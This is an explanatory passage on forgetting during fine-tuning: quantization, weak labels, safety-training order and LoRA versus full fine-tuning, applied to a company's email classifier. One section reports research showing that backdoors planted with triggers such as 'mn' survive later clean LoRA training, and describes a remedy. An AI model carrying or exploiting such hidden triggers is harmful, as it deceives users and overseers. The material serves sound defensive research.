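Larger changes to the weights are more likely to survive rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA for unlearning in Llama 2 7B, with learning rates of 0.0001 or more, then merged the adapters and rounded the model to 4 bits. With one unlearning method, the score on knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell from 59.7 to 58.1 when the LoRA-trained model was rounded, and from 60.1 to 50.2 when the fully fine-tuned model was.

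However, with the methods that protected other knowledge, the fully fine-tuned models in this study reproduced no more of the books after rounding than before, so they did not show the failure that LoRA was meant to prevent. The study is therefore evidence that LoRA can withstand a second rounding in some settings, but only weak evidence that it prevents erased knowledge from returning.

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) adds simulated rounding errors to a model's most sensitive weights during training, so that the unlearning will still work after the real rounding.

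Dettmers and Pagnoni usually used a learning rate of 0.0002 for smaller models, well above the rates common in unlearning, so rounding the merged model is less likely to erase an ordinary QLoRA adapter's changes. But a low learning rate or a short run, either of which can limit forgetting, also produces smaller changes that rounding can erase more easily. The company should test both complaints and sorting by department on the exact merged and rounded model it plans to use.

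## When the noisy labels come first

So far the wrong labels have been in the newest data, and any forgetting was harmful. Suppose the company instead trains its model on the keyword rule's labels first, then on a smaller set that someone has checked by hand. Now the model should forget the mistakes it learned from the rule. A method that protects earlier learning may preserve those mistakes too.

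### Many cheap labels, then a few correct ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a labelling budget between weak labels, which cost 0.1 units each, and correct labels, which cost 1 unit each. They used a fine-tuned model with 0.5 billion parameters to produce the weak labels. They then trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA, first on the weak labels and then on a separate set of correct ones. The table shows the best result at each budget, averaged over three sets of yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%.

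| Budget | Best accuracy (%) | Weak labels, as a share of all labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60 | 100 |
| 65 | 70 | 100 |
| 257 | 77 | 90 |
| 1,025 | 82 | 30 |
| 4,097 | 87 | 0 |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes. When the budget is too small to buy a useful number of correct labels, it is best to buy only weak ones (the quantity-dominant regime). When the budget is large enough to train the model fully on correct labels, weak ones add nothing (quality-dominant). In between, weak labels teach the model the rough task until more of them stop helping, and correct labels then improve the model further (mixed).

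At a budget of 257, a mix with 90% weak labels has about 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, with roughly half the money spent on each kind. At a budget of 1,025, a mix with 30% weak labels has about 420 weak labels and 980 correct ones, with only 4% of the money spent on the weak ones. The best mix at the larger budget is uncertain because two variants of the method reached the same 82% with 90% weak labels.

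These results are from 2024, and a current model would probably need fewer correct labels. Even in 2024, a few hundred correct examples were enough to bring out most of what the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 knew on MMLU, while 1,024 were not reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter model. Mallen and Belrose did not test full fine-tuning or measure the model's earlier abilities, so their experiment shows how to learn a task from mixed labels but not what the model forgets.

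### Which correct labels do the correcting

Training on the noisy labels first may not be worth doing. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa on eight datasets, first with weak labels, mostly from simple rules, and then with a few correct labels. With 50 correct labels per class, or 500 correctly labeled sentences for tasks that involve finding names, training on the weak labels first improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets, compared with training on the correct labels alone. For the company's two classes, 50 labels per class would require only 100 emails.

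Zhu and colleagues also varied how often the correct labels agreed with the weak ones. Performance was best at around 50% agreement and fell substantially above 70%. A correct label that matches the rule's label gives the model no information about the rule's mistakes and may reinforce a false pattern. If the keyword rule labels 90% of emails correctly, hand-checked labels for a random sample will match the rule's labels about 90% of the time. The company should therefore deliberately include emails that the rule probably got wrong, such as grateful messages containing "refund".

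Scattered mistakes can be undone with less targeted training data. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained networks on half of a dataset until they had memorised every label, then continued training on the other half. The networks quickly forgot the mislabelled examples from the first half but forgot rare, correctly labelled ones slowly. In the test on CIFAR-10 photographs, 10% of the labels in each half were wrong, so the later data did not have to be clean. BERT behaved similarly on film reviews. One of the first examples it forgot was a sentence labelled negative that says a piece "works brilliantly".

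The model forgets a random mistake because many similar examples in the second half contradict it. A second batch of labels from the same keyword rule would not contradict the rule's mistakes, so the model would get no training signal to forget them.

### Selective forgetting of unsafe examples

A model can also forget errors that follow a pattern, if later data contradict that pattern. In *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) used LoRA to train LLaMA 7B on a mix of 5,000 examples, some of useful tasks and others of stereotyped, toxic or harmful text, and then trained it on 7,000 safe examples. The stereotyped examples were in effect mislabeled, because the researchers had taken questions that lacked the information needed to answer them and replaced the correct response, "unknown", with a stereotype.

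During the safety training, the model forgot the unsafe examples more than the others from the same dataset. Zhao and colleagues measured forgetting as the fall in word overlap between the model's replies and the ones it had learned. For toxic examples, this fall reached about 60% after 1,000 steps of training on non-toxic text. It was only 19% when the safe examples dealt with stereotypes instead of toxicity, about the same as for unrelated tasks. Evidently, the later data has to address the same kind of fault to cause the larger fall. The model also forgot toxic examples more than non-toxic ones when the later training text was toxic, so opposition between the earlier and later data doesn't fully explain the forgetting.

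The difference grew with model size. The smallest model, a version of GPT-2 with about 334 million parameters, forgot safe and unsafe examples at similar rates, while LLaMA 7B showed the largest difference. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained only the top layer of each model, so it does not depend on LoRA. They suggest larger models are better at distinguishing examples by meaning.

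Safety training lowered the bias score from 0.57 to 0.01, but it also lowered the model's score from 82.4 to 75.7 on a reading test it had just learned. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model on the noisy data again, the bias returned immediately, and over several rounds it grew stronger than before. If the company retrains every month on new emails labelled by its keyword rule, one round of safety training will not be enough.

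Zhao and colleagues had better results when they used forgetting to clean the data. Their method, ForgetFilter, works in four steps:

1. Train a copy of the model on the noisy data.
2. Train that copy on safe examples.
3. Discard every noisy example whose forgetting exceeds 10%.
4. Train the original model on what remains.

This gave a bias score of 0.08 and a reading score of 83.1, so the model avoided most of the bias without losing the new skill. When half of the data was unsafe, the filter's F1 was 91% for stereotypes but only 72% for harmful advice. The filter also needs safe examples that cover the kinds of fault in the data, which the company may not know in advance.

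### Safety training before or after other tasks

The most recent training also has an advantage when the earlier lessons were good ones. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, trained Llama 2 7B on one of three safety tasks and one of three question-answering tasks, in both orders. Each dataset had 2,261 examples, and each result is an average of three runs. These are the average final accuracies over all nine pairs:

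| Order | Safety task (%) | Question answering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety first | 77.6 | 69.2 |
| Safety last | 95.5 | 65.7 |

Putting the safety tasks last raised their scores by 18 points and lowered question-answering scores by less than 4. In every pair, the model lost more points on the first task when that task was safety than when it was question answering.

Comparing drops in percentage points exaggerates the contrast, because the safety tasks started with higher accuracy and had further to fall. In one case, training on toxicity detection lowered accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 61.1% to 51.8%, a drop of only 9 points that removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. The loss of safety was also uneven, with toxicity detection usually losing the most accuracy on statements about Muslims, which an overall average would hide.

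Ung and colleagues explain the effect of order by the shape of the loss after the first task. For small changes to a model that has finished learning the task,

rise in first-task loss ≤ ½ × curvature × (distance the weights move)²

Curvature measures how steeply the loss rises in the worst direction. Two of the three safety tasks ended with much higher curvature than the question-answering tasks, so the same change in the weights could raise their loss more. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting, though across only six tasks. This implies that the effect of task order depends on the particular tasks, and that a safety task with low curvature could come first with little forgetting. The third safety task, which trained the model to respond gracefully to criticism, fits this prediction.

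Training again on 5% of the safety data, or about 113 examples, nearly restored the original safety performance. A company that cannot change the training order can therefore finish by briefly retraining on data for whatever it most needs the model to retain.

More recent work tries to make safety last by introducing it earlier, alongside other material. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) adds safety data between pretraining and fine-tuning. These models stayed safe when the later fine-tuning contained less safety data, while ordinary base models did not. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar benefit from mixing fine-tuning data into pretraining. Coming first is therefore not always a disadvantage, but early exposure may also make mistakes last.

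### How LoRA can preserve an old error

Mistakes from pretraining can persist, and they persist more when later training changes fewer weights. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, pretrained image models with up to 30% wrong labels and then adapted them to other tasks. The wrong labels always hurt performance on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches after training on photographs. The gap between models with noisy and clean pretraining was largest when the researchers trained only a new output layer, smaller with LoRA, and smallest with full fine-tuning, though it was still significant in the larger model.

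In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) studied backdoors, a more deliberate kind of error in language models. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger, such as the letters "mn", appears. Luong and Chen planted backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA, then trained each model on clean data. The table shows how often the trigger still worked, averaged over the three models and two triggers.

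| Clean training data | After full fine-tuning (%) | After LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 36 | 98 |
| Product reviews (CR) | 55 | 96 |
| Grammar judgements (CoLA) | 99.6 | 100 |

LoRA left the backdoor almost intact in every case. Full fine-tuning weakened it on the two review tasks but not on the grammar task. The methods' average accuracy on normal inputs differed by about 2 points or less, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

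Luong and Chen argue that low rank is not the main reason. In a simplified linear model, they proved that LoRA removes the backdoor if its correction is multiplied by more than

(b/g) × (σ_original/σ_LoRA)

where b is how strongly the original weights favour the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. The letter g is how strongly LoRA's correction favours the right answer, minus the most that the trigger can change this. The two σ values are the strengths of the largest components of the original matrix and of the correction. If b and g are equal and the original component is 20 times as strong, a multiplier above 20 is enough.

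In real models, LoRA's largest component was far weaker than the original model's, and its direction partly overlapped with the original model's directions. When Luong and Chen scaled up a trained adapter in LLaMA, the trigger stopped working beyond a certain scale, as the theory predicts. But multiplying the adapter by 128 also reduced normal accuracy.

They suggest that LoRA's corrections were weak partly because the models could already do most of the later task. That does not explain LLaMA's results on film reviews, where the model started at 51% accuracy, about the level of guessing. LoRA raised it to 96%, yet the trigger still worked every time. LoRA can evidently learn almost a whole task while leaving an earlier error intact.

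Their remedy, RoRA, randomly switches off some of the original weights during training, so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself. It also pushes the adapter away from the original directions, and after training it enlarges the correction until its largest component matches that of the original weights. On film reviews, the triggers then worked only 2% to 17% of the time. But a strong component in a new direction is close to what Shuttleworth and colleagues called an intruder dimension and linked to forgetting. Luong and Chen measured only the backdoor and accuracy on the new task, so RoRA may also remove useful knowledge that their tests would not detect.

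The LoRA model did forget the unsafe examples in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, probably because the later data directly contradicted them. In the backdoor experiment, by contrast, the clean data never contained the trigger, so no example contradicted the hidden rule. *LUNE* (2025) reports that LoRA removed unwanted knowledge more successfully than full fine-tuning when the training examples explicitly countered it. Hand-checked emails without the word "refund" could therefore leave the keyword rule's mistake in the company's model, however accurate it becomes on other messages.

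### Choosing the order and the method

If the company has both noisy and correct labels for the same task, it should normally train on the correct ones last. Removing the mistakes and retraining from the original model is safer, because later training on correct labels may only hide what the model learned from the mistakes. If the two stages teach different skills, the company should finish with the skill that would be worse to lose, or briefly repeat that skill's training at the end.

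Using a separate LoRA adapter for the noisy stage has a practical advantage, because the company can delete the adapter along with its mistakes and start again. Merging it into the model before training a second adapter would put those mistakes into the frozen weights, and LoRA had trouble removing the backdoors from frozen weights.

The choice for the correcting stage is less clear. LoRA is reasonable to try first if the company knows which mistakes to target and has examples that contradict them. Full fine-tuning may remove more of the mistakes nobody has noticed, but it did not do so reliably, and it may also erase more of the model's useful abilities. With either method, rounding the finished model to 4 bits could undo small corrections, as it undid unlearning in the models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

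None of these studies compared the two methods after training on weak labels while also measuring earlier abilities. The company could run this comparison on a small scale by correcting two copies of the same noisily trained model, one with each method. It would then test both on refund emails, other complaints and sorting by department, because the copy that makes fewer mistakes on refund emails could easily be the one that has become worse at sorting.
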